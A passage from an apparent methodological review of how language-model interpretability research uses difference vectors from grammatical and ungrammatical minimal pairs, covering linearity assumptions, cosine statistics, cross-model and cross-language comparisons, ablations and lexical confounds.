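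These arguments justify comparing the probabilities of paired sentences, but they do not show that a model's activations are a sum of a message part and a grammar part. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for such a grammar part. They assumed that BLiMP pairs hold the message constant and broke activations down with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few components from a large learned set. They then removed the components that were most active for ungrammatical sentences. This often made ungrammatical sentences more probable, as expected if those components register errors, but it usually changed the probability of grammatical sentences too. Across 13 phenomena and six models, only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2, passed all three of their tests for a component specific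 to errors. The result shows that keeping the message constant in the data is not enough to make grammar easy to separate inside the model. It does not rule out a separate grammar part, because the autoencoders may have missed the right components or merged them with others, as Hardy and Padó note.

### The recorded position

The activation also has to come from a token where the model has the information, and even the edited word can be too early. After "The dog bark", the model has not yet encountered a definite error, because "bark" could be a noun, as in "The dog bark woke the neighbours". Only the full stop rules that out. A difference vector from "bark" could therefore reflect the verb ending, the unexpectedness of the word and the beginnings of a different interpretation, but no settled response to an agreement error. The full stop is a better place to record, if information about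 the subject's number and the verb's form has reached that token. A small difference there could mean that the model does not represent the error, or that it represents it at another token.

### Whether the contributions add up

Subtraction also assumes that the model's activations are sums of parts and that the phenomenon contributes in the same direction in every context. Both assumptions belong to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activation space. In the additive form of this hypothesis, an activation is a fixed starting vector plus a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

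Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define linear representation using pairs similar to this field's minimal pairs, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Switching sentences changes the probabilities the model assigns for one concept, here male or female, but not those for any concept that can vary independently of it. The model represents the concept linearly if the activation differences from all such pairs point in the same direction. Park and colleagues prove that adding a vector in this direction would change the target concept without changing the others.

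Grammaticality fits this definition awkwardly. Two sentences that differ in agreement can share a subject or a verb, but not both, so the method needs four sentences instead of two.

The evidence in the paper also comes from outside the intermediate layers, where most researchers compute difference vectors. Sentence pairs that meet the definition are hard to find, so Park and colleagues mostly tested pairs of single words, using the vectors with which Llama-2-7B converts its last activation into probabilities for the next word. For 26 of 27 concepts, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. One of the 26 was the difference between a verb's basic form and its "-s" form, which corresponds to v in the agreement example, the part a researcher wants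 to remove.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. For example, a linear probe can succeed as long as grammatical and ungrammatical sentences lie on opposite sides of a boundary, even if the difference vectors all cross it at different angles. A successful probe for grammaticality therefore does not establish that an error adds the same vector to every sentence.

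If we stretch and shear the activation space, the shared content of a pair still cancels because both activations change in the same way, but the cosine similarity between difference vectors can change. Park and colleagues show that training does not determine which coordinates are right for the last layer, since we can transform the activations and the output word vectors together without changing any of the model's probabilities. They propose coordinates in which concepts that vary independently are at right angles. So a high cosine similarity between difference vectors depends partly on the choice of coordinates, even when the shared content does cancel.

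### Nonlinear steps

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, adds each layer's update to a running total called the residual stream. Each layer computes its update nonlinearly from that whole total, so contributions are not guaranteed to add up, even though the updates are summed.

Subtraction can fail to cancel the content two sentences share when a layer is nonlinear. For example, let the number c be the shared content and d the contribution of the edit, and suppose that a layer squares their sum. The difference between the edited and unedited versions is (c + d)² − c², or 2cd + d², which still depends on c. With d = 1, the difference is 3 when c is 1 and 11 when c is 5.

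Transformers do not square their activations like this, but several of their steps have a similar effect. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the weight it gives each token depends on how that token scores relative to the others. Most models also rescale the running total to a standard size before each update, so one strong component reduces the relative size of the rest. Finally, each of the model's neurons computes a weighted sum of the activation and passes it through a curve, which in a simple version replaces negative values with zero.

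Such a neuron can produce an agreement term without detecting agreement in general. Suppose it adds S and V and replaces negative results with zero. Its output is 2 for "The dog barks" and 0 for the other three sentences, including the grammatical "The dogs bark". The difference is 2 for the singular pair and 0 for the plural pair, which averages to 1. The neuron therefore contributes to 2g in the balanced design, even though it detects only a singular subject with a singular verb. A researcher can catch this by looking at the singular and plural pairs separately as well as at their mean. This neuron and a second one that responded only to a plural subject with a plural verb would together distinguish agreement from disagreement.

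An exclusive or (XOR) is a property that depends on whether two others match or differ. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers whether models represent XORs as a side effect of some other useful computation. One reply suggests this could happen because a neuron that helps represent two features may be closer to its limit when both are present, which makes the model's representation of one feature depend on the other.

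If that is right, a g above zero is weak evidence that a model tracks agreement. It would be useful to compare g with the same calculation for two properties that no rule connects, such as subject number and verb tense. "The dog barked", "The dog will bark", "The dogs barked" and "The dogs will bark" are all grammatical. If the interaction term for these sentences were as large as g, the size of g would be little evidence that the model tracks agreement.

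Experiments are needed to determine how serious these problems are in practice. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) stresses that linear representation remains a hypothesis and that many of the things transformers do are highly nonlinear. It also notes that a model may fit more features into its activation space than the space has dimensions, by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles. The projection of an activation onto g would then include small amounts of other features, even if features combine by simple addition.

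### A consistent direction

Contributions can add exactly and still have no common direction. Yao and colleagues mention the circular representations of days and months that researchers have found in language models. No single direction captures these representations. If the twelve months are spaced evenly around a circle, the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, and all twelve steps add up to zero. Averaging the difference vectors for "one month later" over all twelve months would therefore give zero, even with flawless pairs and a model that represents the months precisely.

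The method could fail in a similar way for agreement. The activation might shift in one direction when an "-s" is missing, as in "\*The dog bark", and in the opposite direction when there is an extra one, as in "\*The dogs barks". The balanced average would cancel this response to errors along with the verb ending, because both change sign between the two kinds of pair. Balancing therefore keeps only the response that is the same for both errors. Other violations might produce that response too, if it is a general response to something being wrong.

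### Pure insertion in brain imaging

Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued over the same logic for much longer. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, credit the nineteenth-century scientist Franciscus Donders with first applying subtraction to the mind. Donders measured how quickly people responded when only one response was possible and when they had to choose. He took the extra time in the second case to be the time needed to choose.

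Early brain-imaging studies extended the method from measuring time to measuring brain activity. Researchers scanned people doing two tasks, the second of which involved an additional mental process, and subtracted the first scan from the second. They attributed the remaining activity to the additional process. That inference requires what psychologists call pure insertion, which means that the additional process doesn't change the others or trigger new ones.

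*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), by Karl Friston, Cathy Price and colleagues, argued that the brain does not meet this condition. Its example was a part of the temporal lobe that responds when people recognise objects. The response changed greatly when people also retrieved the object's name, although name retrieval alone did not activate the region. A researcher who studied only name retrieval would have concluded that the region played no part in it.

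Instead of subtraction, they recommended factorial designs, which vary two or more conditions in every combination. For example, if objects are present or absent and naming is required or not, there are four scans. The researcher can compute the effect of objects with naming and again without it, then subtract one effect from the other. In their 2011 review *Modules and brain mapping*, Friston and Price describe this interaction as "a difference in a difference". If it is zero, the two processes contribute independently, at least in that region; otherwise, it measures how much one depends on the other. They wrote that factorial designs had by then become the mainstay of the field, and that their "first misconception" had been to associate the result of a subtraction with the added process. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a 2025 primer on measuring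 brain activity with light, still teaches subtraction as a useful starting point.

The four agreement sentences form a factorial design, with subject number and verb form as the conditions. Critics of subtraction treated interactions as a threat to its conclusions, but here the interaction between subject and verb is the thing to measure. The problem of pure insertion also applies to this interaction, because g could itself depend on the topic.

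Researchers can test this by adding the topic as a third condition. They would compute g separately from the four sentences about dogs and four matching sentences about senators, then compare the two vectors. *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* (Price, Moore and Friston, 1997) describes a complementary approach, which is to compare several pairs of tasks that share one component but otherwise differ in many ways, and look for the effect common to all of them. For agreement, that would mean combining "barks" and "bark" with "is" and "are" and with "has" and "have", so that no one ending could account for what the pairs have in common. If g pointed in a different direction for each topic or verb, the context would still be affecting the vector, even if the researcher had balanced the pairs carefully.

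## Whether pairs that test the same rule give similar vectors

If subtraction isolates a phenomenon, difference vectors from pairs that test the same rule should point in similar directions, even when the sentences are otherwise unrelated. The vector from "The dog barks/\*bark" should resemble the one from "The senator votes/\*vote" much more than it resembles the vector from an island violation.

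A high cosine similarity could arise only because a few large entries dominate all of a model's activations, so researchers have to compare similarity within a class of pairs with similarity between classes. Even a clear gap does not show that the shared direction encodes the rule, since pairs that all swap "herself" for "itself" would also give similar vectors.

### What a low cosine means

Many of the cosines in this research are small, but a small cosine does not rule out a consistent direction. Suppose each difference vector is the sum of a part that all the pairs share and noise peculiar to one pair. Let the shared part have squared length a and the noise a typical squared length b, and let the noise be independent from pair to pair and average out to zero. The expected dot product of two difference vectors is then a, and each has a squared length of about a + b, so:

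expected cosine ≈ a / (a + b)

With a = 1 and b = 9, two pairs have an expected cosine of only 0.1. Averaging n pairs leaves the shared part alone but divides the squared length of the noise by n. For the means of two separate groups of n pairs:

expected cosine ≈ a / (a + b/n)

With 100 pairs in each group, this is 1/1.09, or about 0.92. We can also calculate it from the pairwise cosine c alone, as nc / (1 + (n − 1)c). This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with more questions.

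| Cosine between single pairs | Means of 10 pairs | Means of 100 pairs | Means of 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A direction can be reliable even for single pairs when the cosines between their difference vectors are low. Suppose the noise with b = 9 spreads evenly over 100 perpendicular directions. Its variance along the shared direction is then 0.09, so its standard deviation is 0.3. The shared part has length 1, more than three times as much, so nearly every difference vector still has a positive component along the shared direction.

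An average cosine can also hide distinct groups. In the earlier agreement example, the verb-ending vector was three times as long as the agreement vector. Two singular pairs have a cosine of 1, as do two plural pairs, but a singular and a plural pair have a cosine of −0.8. An equal mixture averages 0.1, the same as the noisy pairs above, although its vectors form two tight groups pointing in nearly opposite directions. A histogram of the cosines would distinguish the two cases.

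A thousand pairs also make it easy to get a stable mean, and that mean can reflect something other than the rule being tested. For example, Said and colleagues found a highly reproducible vector for AfroLlama, but it was measuring sentence length.

### Agreement between 104 models

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest test of the prediction, using 104 models with about 14 million to 20 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. In Llama-2-7B, for example, they recorded activations at layers 5, 11, 16, 22 and 27.

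They first asked whether different models treat the same pairs as similar. Cosine similarity cannot compare vectors from two models directly. The smallest model has 128 entries per activation and the largest have 6,144, and even two models of the same size have no common set of coordinates. The researchers compared lists of neighbours instead:

1. Draw a random tenth of the pairs in a language.
2. For each pair, list the pairs whose difference vectors are most similar to its own in one model. The list contains 1% of the sample.
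3. Make the same list with a second model.
4. Calculate what share of the two lists is the same, and average over all pairs.

Two models with unrelated lists would score about 0.01. The average over all combinations of models was 0.471 in English, 0.414 in Chinese and 0.139 in Russian. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models agree more in languages that are better represented in their training data.

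English and Chinese are harder to compare directly because their lists differ in length. A random tenth of a dataset contains about 100 pairs from each paradigm, so every pair has about 99 others from its own paradigm. If two models picked neighbours at random, but only from the right paradigm, their expected score would be the length of the list divided by 99.

| Language | Neighbours listed | Score from choosing within the paradigm at random | Observed average |
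|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67 | 0.68 | 0.471 |
| Chinese | 38 | 0.38 | 0.414 |
| Russian | 45 | 0.45 | 0.139 |

The Chinese result is better by this standard. The English average is well below what two models would score if they only sorted the pairs by paradigm. The Russian average is low under any interpretation.

Comparing models within the Chinese results provides better evidence for the role of training data. The Chinese scores had two peaks. When Zhou and colleagues mapped the models by how well they agreed with one another, most bilingual and multilingual models fell into one cluster and most English-only models into another. Models from the same family also clustered together. Many of the 104 models are different sizes or chat versions of one another, so they are not 104 independent confirmations.

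For Russian, another possible explanation is the dataset. RuBLiMP's sentences come from real text and vary far more than BLiMP's templates, which should make the difference vectors noisier in any model. Comparing languages within a single model is one way to check this. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) selected the 1% of units (individual entries of the activations) whose absolute activation at the last token had the largest statistical difference between each paradigm's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then repeated the selection on two separate halves of each paradigm. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, whose training covered more than 140 languages, the two sets of units overlapped by 82.5% in English, 81.6% in Chinese and 66.0% in Russian. The lower overlap in Russian fits an explanation based on the sentences,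 although the model may also have learned Russian less well.

Across seven models, the overlap between halves ranged from 63% to 95% for BLiMP's 67 paradigms. Chance would give 1%, and a control that randomly split grammatical sentences into two false classes gave 1.03%. So the response to a paradigm reflects much more than the quirks of particular sentences. But each half contained 500 pairs, and averages over that many pairs can be stable even when individual pairs are only slightly similar.

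### Narrow paradigms and broad families

BLiMP and SLING also group their phenomena into fields, such as morphology or syntax, so they classify their pairs at three levels. Zhou and colleagues averaged the cosines over all 104 models and compared pairs from the same class with pairs from different classes. They left out Russian because the models agreed so little on it.

Pairs from the same paradigm gave much more similar vectors than pairs from different paradigms. This gap roughly halved when pairs were grouped by phenomenon, and halved again when they were grouped by field.

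Some of the gap for a phenomenon could come from the paradigms inside it. BLiMP averages about 5.6 paradigms per phenomenon, so if all phenomena were the same size, about 18% of the comparisons within a phenomenon would be between pairs from the same paradigm. If only those comparisons showed extra similarity, the gap for a phenomenon would be about 18% of the gap for a paradigm. It is about half, so different paradigms of one phenomenon share something, whether that is the rule or the words they use.

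Similarity also varies widely between phenomena, which the average doesn't show. Zhou and colleagues found that the anaphor agreement paradigms resembled one another, and so did the determiner-noun agreement paradigms, but the paradigms BLiMP groups as irregular forms did not. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found much the same with their units. The table gives the average overlap between two paradigms, where the overlap expected by chance is 1%.

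| Phenomenon | Overlap within the phenomenon | Overlap with other phenomena |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 40.3% | 9.5% |
| Anaphor agreement | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| Island effects | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Irregular forms | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Quantifiers | 2.1% | 3.0% |

Two quantifier paradigms shared fewer units with each other than a quantifier paradigm shared with one from another phenomenon. Yet each quantifier paradigm had its own consistent set of units. So a linguist's category can be useful for describing English without matching any one direction or set of units in a model.

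Determiner-noun agreement provides the strongest evidence for a representation broader than a single paradigm. Two of its paradigms shared 86% of their units, even though one changes the noun ("this sketch/\*sketches") and the other changes the determiner, so a repeated word swap cannot easily explain the overlap. But unit overlap is a looser measure than cosine similarity, because the same units can respond in two paradigms without the difference vectors pointing the same way.

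Some paradigms also have similar vectors even though linguists put them in different categories. Zhou and colleagues found that the vectors for one paradigm of binding (the rules for what a pronoun can refer to) were very similar to those for anaphor agreement. They suggest that such cases could help linguists refine their categories. A linguist would first need to rule out the simpler explanation that the vectors are similar because both involve words like "herself".

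### Similar meanings and similar vectors

If shared content cancels, the difference vectors for two pairs should be no more alike when the sentences have similar meanings. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a separate model that turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning. They compared the cosine between the meaning vectors of the grammatical sentences with the cosine between the difference vectors.

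Similarity in meaning and similarity between difference vectors were weakly correlated in both English and Chinese, but many cases went against the trend. "Stephanie imagined that Omar respected her/\*herself" and "Beth thinks that Ronald hates her/\*herself" had difference vectors with a cosine above 0.6, but the cosine between their meanings was below 0.3. Other pairs had similar meanings but dissimilar difference vectors.

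Zhou and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that the difference vectors depend on context. They may be right, but the correlation could appear even if all the shared content cancelled. Sentences from one BLiMP paradigm share a template and a restricted vocabulary, so they tend to have similar meanings. They also tend to have similar difference vectors because they contain the same violation. Mixing paradigms would therefore produce a correlation by itself. A better test would calculate the correlation within each paradigm, where the violation is constant.

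The sampling also makes the strength of the correlation hard to interpret. The researchers drew 1,000 comparisons from each band of difference-vector similarity, such as 0.8 to 0.9, so rare values had as much weight as common ones. This shows the whole range well, but the correlation in such a sample can differ from the correlation among all possible comparisons.

### English and Chinese

A stricter test asks whether the same kind of rule gives similar vectors in two languages. Zhou and colleagues chose three categories that BLiMP and SLING both cover:

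- anaphor agreement, as in "girls … themselves"
- polarity items, such as "ever"
- filler-gap dependencies, which link a word such as "who" to an empty position later in the sentence

They computed difference vectors for 39 paradigms with Llama-3.1-8B, a multilingual model.

On a two-dimensional map of the results, the pairs grouped mainly by language, but the researchers report that each English category was closest on average to the matching Chinese category.

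The average cosines give this claim little support. All are below 0.05, and the largest, between English and Chinese anaphor agreement, is 0.04853. English polarity items have an average cosine of 0.01783 with Chinese polarity items and 0.01780 with Chinese filler-gap dependencies. This difference of 0.00003 is far too small to matter when the Chinese averages come from only three paradigms in one category and two in the other.

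The pattern also fails when we start from Chinese and look for the closest English category. Chinese polarity items are slightly closer to English anaphor agreement (0.01883) than to English polarity items (0.01783). Chinese filler-gap dependencies are nearly twice as close to English anaphor agreement (0.02735) as to English filler-gap dependencies (0.01426). Only anaphor agreement matches in both directions.

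Even that match is hard to interpret, because eight of the 18 Chinese anaphor paradigms are baselines in which both sentences are grammatical. Their difference vectors cannot contain a response to an error, but they can still contain differences between pronouns, such as male versus female. English anaphor pairs often differ in the same way.

The mean difference vectors for two languages could still be more similar than a low average cosine between their pairs suggests. With many pairs, the cosine between the means approaches the average cosine across the two languages divided by the geometric mean of the average cosines within each language. Suppose the average cosine between English and Chinese pairs is 0.05. If the average within each language is 0.5, the cosine between the means is only 0.1, but if the average within each language is 0.1, the cosine between the means is 0.5. Comparing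 the means directly would show which case is closer to the truth.

Chinese and English also share few of the units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues identified. In Gemma-3-4B, Chinese and English agreement paradigms shared an average of 2.2% of their units, against 10.0% for Russian and English. For number agreement in Chinese anaphors, the overlap with English agreement was 1.04%, which is about chance. When the same team compared subject-verb agreement in 57 languages, syntactically similar languages tended to share more units, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Among all 90 languages they examined, Czech and Serbo-Croatian overlapped most, at 72%. English and Chinese are therefore a difficult pair in which to look for a common representation, especially as Chinese has no subject-verb agreement.

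### The Syntactic Sensitivity Index

Duan and colleagues turned the comparison within and between classes into a single number, the Syntactic Sensitivity Index (SSI):

SSI = average cosine within a phenomenon − average cosine between phenomena

If difference vectors from the same phenomenon have an average cosine of 0.30 and those from different phenomena have an average of 0.25, the index is 0.05. The subtraction prevents a model from getting a high score just because all its difference vectors are alike. It also removes any response common to all errors, so the index measures only what is specific to a phenomenon.

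The index rose by 0.0208 during training. Duan and colleagues describe the rise as gradual, with a "critical period" when it was fastest. Although 0.02 is small compared with the maximum cosine of 1, a shared component of that size could still yield a stable mean. If the vectors from any two pairs had a cosine of 0.02 and nothing else in common, the means of two groups of 100 pairs would have an expected cosine of 0.67.

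The index's growth during training is more informative than its level, because even an untrained model can have a positive index when pairs share a word swap. Shared swaps alone can't explain the growth, but other explanations remain. The model might learn to represent verb endings more consistently, which would make "barks" minus "bark" more similar to "sings" minus "sing" and raise the index even if the model never compared a verb with its subject. The index could also rise because the noise shrank while the shared part stayed the same.

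Duan and colleagues also trained models from different random starting values. The index had almost the same profile across layers each time (correlation 0.98), but the neurons most sensitive to syntax overlapped by only 1.49%. These "neurons" are entries of the activations, since their total of 9,216 is 12 layers times 768 entries.

The models may have learned the same grammar despite the low overlap, because the order of the entries in an activation is arbitrary. If we shuffle the entries and rearrange the model's weights to match, the model makes exactly the same predictions. Entry 300 in one model therefore has no particular counterpart in another model that started from different random values. The layers have a fixed order, so it makes sense to compare them. Within a layer, the neighbour lists that Zhou and colleagues used would be a fairer comparison, because shuffling the entries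 does not affect cosines. The main text and the appendix also contradict each other on whether the models converge late in training, so it is unclear how their similarity develops.

Duan and colleagues also compared the index with trained support vector machines and regression classifiers. A classifier does not need parallel difference vectors, so it could classify perfectly even if the index was close to zero. It can also combine any clues that happen to separate the training sentences. The index is not trained, so it cannot fit such clues, but it can miss a distinction that a classifier would find.

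### Syntactic neurons or general damage

Duan and colleagues tested whether the sensitive neurons matter by disabling neurons and measuring the model's perplexity on grammatical sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, so a perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose by 631 and 16,414 points in the experiments.

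Increases this large suggest general damage. A model with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 if it gave every token the same probability. A perplexity above 16,414 means an average surprisal above 9.7 nats, compared with 10.8 when all tokens are equally likely. Such a model has lost most of its information about which words are likely, including information about their topics and meanings.

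We can estimate how much losing one rule would raise a model's perplexity. Suppose a model assigned nearly all its probability to "barks" after "The dog", and then lost subject-verb agreement but nothing else. It would split that probability evenly between "barks" and "bark", halving the probability of the correct form. In a five-token sentence, halving one token's probability multiplies the perplexity by the fifth root of 2, an increase of about 15%. Even halving every token's probability would only double the perplexity.

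Perplexity on grammatical sentences is also a problematic measure because it rises whenever a model gets worse at predicting text, whatever the reason. To show that the neurons have a syntactic function, researchers need to show that disabling them makes the model worse at distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues identified the units for a paradigm from half of its pairs, set those units to zero, and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points when they disabled the same number of random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.9 in Gemma-3-4B. A drop in accuracy is better evidence that the units play a role in grammar than a rise in perplexity is, because damage that affects both sentences of a pair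 equally does not change which one the model prefers.

### Mean difference vectors during training

Pairwise cosines measure how similar the difference vectors are, but not whether their mean can classify new sentences. Muckatira and colleagues tested the mean as a classifier during training. They trained small models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on English web text for 2,000 steps, saving a copy every 100 steps. Most of their analysis uses three 60-million-parameter models that started from different random values.

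They split the pairs of each BLiMP paradigm into exposed and unexposed pairs. A pair counted as exposed if either version of its critical phrase appeared word for word in the training text. The critical phrase is the shortest stretch of text that includes both the edit and the context needed to judge it, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches". The models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs first, typically several hundred steps before they did on unexposed pairs.

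The researchers then used the mean difference vector from the exposed pairs to score the sentences in the unexposed pairs. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. Chance is 0.5. They analysed five paradigms, chosen because the models learned them neither too early nor too late:

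| Paradigm | Example | How well the mean separated new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement 1 | Raymond is selling this sketch/\*sketches. | Clear improvement |
| Subject-verb agreement 1 | Paula references/\*reference Robert. | Clear improvement |
| Existential "there" | There is soon/\*willing to be a cat existing. | Clear improvement |
| Irregular past participles | The mushroom went/\*gone bad. | Well above chance from early on |
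| Subject-verb agreement 2 | The students/\*student perform. | Close to chance |

The improvement in three paradigms supports the prediction, since a direction from one set of pairs carried over to phrases the model had not encountered. But the unexposed pairs come from the same templates as the exposed ones, so this tests generalization to new words but not to new sentence structures.

Irregular past participles show that a vector can separate sentences well even when the model has not learned the rule. The mean vector already separated these sentences early in training, when the model's preferences were still close to chance (it preferred the grammatical sentence in only 47% of pairs at step 200). The vector may have been detecting forms such as "gone", which are always wrong in this paradigm, before the model had learned that they were wrong.

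Muckatira and colleagues also found that the effective rank of the difference vectors generally increased, meaning the vectors varied along more directions. They interpret this as the grammatical concept spreading over a larger subspace. But effective rank leaves out the mean, so the increase could equally come from the part of each difference specific to one pair. Pairs of grammatical sentences that differ by a harmless word change would provide a baseline.

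The models learned the second subject-verb paradigm, preferring the grammatical sentence in 83% of its pairs by step 2,000. It is therefore puzzling that the mean difference vector barely separated the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. Information about the subject also seems to have reached the verb, because one attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens, greatly increased the weight it gave to the subject when processing the verb. Muckatira and colleagues do not explain the poor separation, but there are possible reasons in their procedure.

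In "The students/\*student perform", the sentences differ in the subject, but the researchers recorded the activation at the verb they share. This measurement is cleaner, but the difference is likely to be smaller than at an edited word. The choice of the last layer does not explain the result, since this paradigm stayed closer to chance than the first one across all layers.

Position cannot fully explain the difference, because the two sentences in "Paula references/\*reference Robert" also share "Robert". The balance of singular and plural subjects may also matter. A name like "Paula" is always singular, so the correct verb always has an "-s". If the first paradigm contains many such subjects, its mean difference vector will retain some of the verb ending, which helps to classify new sentences from the same paradigm. The second paradigm changes the subject between singular and plural, so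 it cannot use names. If its singular and plural subjects are better balanced, their contributions cancel and leave only the weaker agreement term.

Scoring sentences one at a time makes a weak term hard to detect. Suppose an error always lowers a sentence's score by 1, but differences in topic and wording give the scores a standard deviation of 5. The grammatical sentence then outscores its partner in every pair, but a random grammatical sentence outscores a random ungrammatical one only about 56% of the time, if the scores follow a bell curve. Hu and colleagues found the same problem with sentence probabilities. Counting how often the grammatical sentence outscores its partner would show whether the second subject-verb paradigm lacks a consistent direction or has one that variation between sentences obscures.

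## What else remains in the difference, and how to control for it

Difference vectors from the same paradigm can resemble one another for many reasons besides the rule the paradigm tests. The ungrammatical sentences may all contain the same wrong word, or they may tend to be longer, less probable or stranger than their partners. Averaging over more pairs does not remove such differences, so each needs its own control.

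### The edited word

Zhou and colleagues illustrate high similarity with "herself/\*itself" pairs, which share the same word change as well as the same grammatical rule. The same is true of their Chinese examples, in which the ungrammatical sentence always adds the question particle *ma*. In both cases, the similarity could come from the words alone.

Word form has a strong effect on activations. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared pairs of sentences that share a word but not its meaning, such as "bank" in finance and "bank" by a river, with pairs that use synonyms. In all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations at the target word were more alike when the sentences shared the word than when they shared the meaning. In Llama-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for shared words and 0.076 for shared meanings. The gap narrowed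 in GPT-2's later layers but did not close. These figures do not apply directly to BLiMP because they come from neurons inside each layer, not from the residual stream, and cover only nouns and verbs with several meanings.

Ait Hou and Hwa removed much of the effect. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activation for a synonym from the average for the word itself, then found the main directions along which these differences varied. Removing 20 of those directions shrank the gap by 37% to 51%. After they removed 50, shared meaning mattered more than a shared word. A researcher could do the same for pronouns or verb endings, but would have to find new directions for those words.

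Besides reading at a later shared token, a simpler control is to compute the mean difference vector from one set of words and test it on another. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed the mean from 150 alternation pairs, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight", and tested it on 100 pairs with different predicates. A vector that passes this test cannot depend on particular verbs, but it can still depend on "not", which appears in every negative English sentence. For reflexive pronouns, a researcher would have to hold out the swapped words too, for instance by computing the vector from "herself" and "itself" and testing it on "themselves" and "himself".

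Another useful control is to measure how well words alone separate the two classes. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes vectors computed from stories about a concept and stories about its opposite. Across 1,036 pairs of concepts, a score based only on which words appeared in a story distinguished the two kinds with a median AUROC of 0.986. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports similar results for mathematical concepts. Word statistics separated texts about a concept from other texts with an AUROC of 0.98, while vectors from the models' activations reached only 0.72 to 0.79. Separating the classes therefore doesn't show that a vector represents anything beyond vocabulary.

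*From Stories to Features* includes a more direct test, which masks the words that best distinguish the two kinds of story. For most of the ten concept pairs tested, the vector's direction stayed largely the same. This test does not work for minimal pairs, because the distinguishing word is the edit itself.

The word-only baseline is still useful for BLiMP. It would do very well on the paradigm in which forms like "gone" are always wrong. But it could do no better than chance on a set with equal numbers of "The dog barks", "The dogs bark", "\*The dog bark" and "\*The dogs barks". A word-based score adds one number for the subject and one for the verb. The grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contain each subject and each verb equally often, so their average scores are the same.

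For a vector computed at the edited word, another useful baseline is the difference between the two words' input vectors, before any layer has processed them. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang and colleagues used this baseline when pushing a model's output from one word towards another. It scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 1.28 for a vector from contrasting prompts, so the prompts contributed something beyond the bare words. A grammaticality vector should beat the same baseline on new sentences. Even if it does, it could still encode word identity, because later layers may represent a word differently from its input vector.

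### Shared vocabulary and templates

Sentences generated from one template share much more than the edited word. Newman, Ang and colleagues (*Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2021) showed that a small vocabulary can make a model look better than it is. They kept the templates for subject-verb agreement but replaced the few verbs with about a thousand others. On BLiMP's templates, the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 fell from 91% to 75%. Across the models they tested, accuracy was generally lower for verbs to which the model assigned low probability in context.

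Newman and colleagues tested probabilities, but a difference vector computed from a few common verbs has the same weakness. It may capture how the model handles those verbs and fail on others.

Li and Kim examined whether surface similarity explains why a vector from one paradigm can classify sentences from another. For each pair of paradigms, they compared sentence lengths, shared words and the model's activations. All three measures correlated with accuracy, but accuracy stayed well above chance after a regression controlled for them. They calculated the measures from the grammatical sentences only, so the regression could miss paradigms whose ungrammatical sentences share the same wrong words. Testing the vector on sentences from a different source is a stricter control, because the templates change along with the words.

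### Length, tokenisation and word order

An edit that rearranges a sentence can leave one version ending in a verb and the other in a noun, as in BLiMP's island pairs. Difference vectors computed at the last word could then be similar across pairs just because each subtracts a noun's activation from a verb's, so it is better to compute them at the final punctuation mark.

An added word also shifts the position of every later token, as "not" does in "We will not finish". Nguyen and colleagues kept other changes out of their English pairs by using only sentences with a form of "be" or a verb like "will". Negating "He swims" gives "He does not swim", which also adds "does" and changes "swims" to "swim".

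Tokenizers also cause problems. In Chinese, the tokenizer sometimes merged the negative word *bu* with the following verb into a single token. In those cases, Nguyen and colleagues compared the merged token in the negative sentence with the plain verb in the positive one, so the verb was no longer the same token in both sentences.

Newman and colleagues kept only verbs whose singular and plural forms were both single tokens. The same filter would ensure that "barks" and "bark" have the same number of tokens. However, it cut their list from 3,562 verbs to between 980 and 1,265, depending on the model, and it tends to remove rarer verbs, which are needed to tell whether a result depends on a small vocabulary.

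When the sentences in a pair cannot be the same length, a researcher can compare the mean difference vector with a length vector, as Said and colleagues did for sentiment. The length vector could come from grammatical sentences of different lengths, such as "The dog barks" and "The old dog barks".

### Faulty pairs

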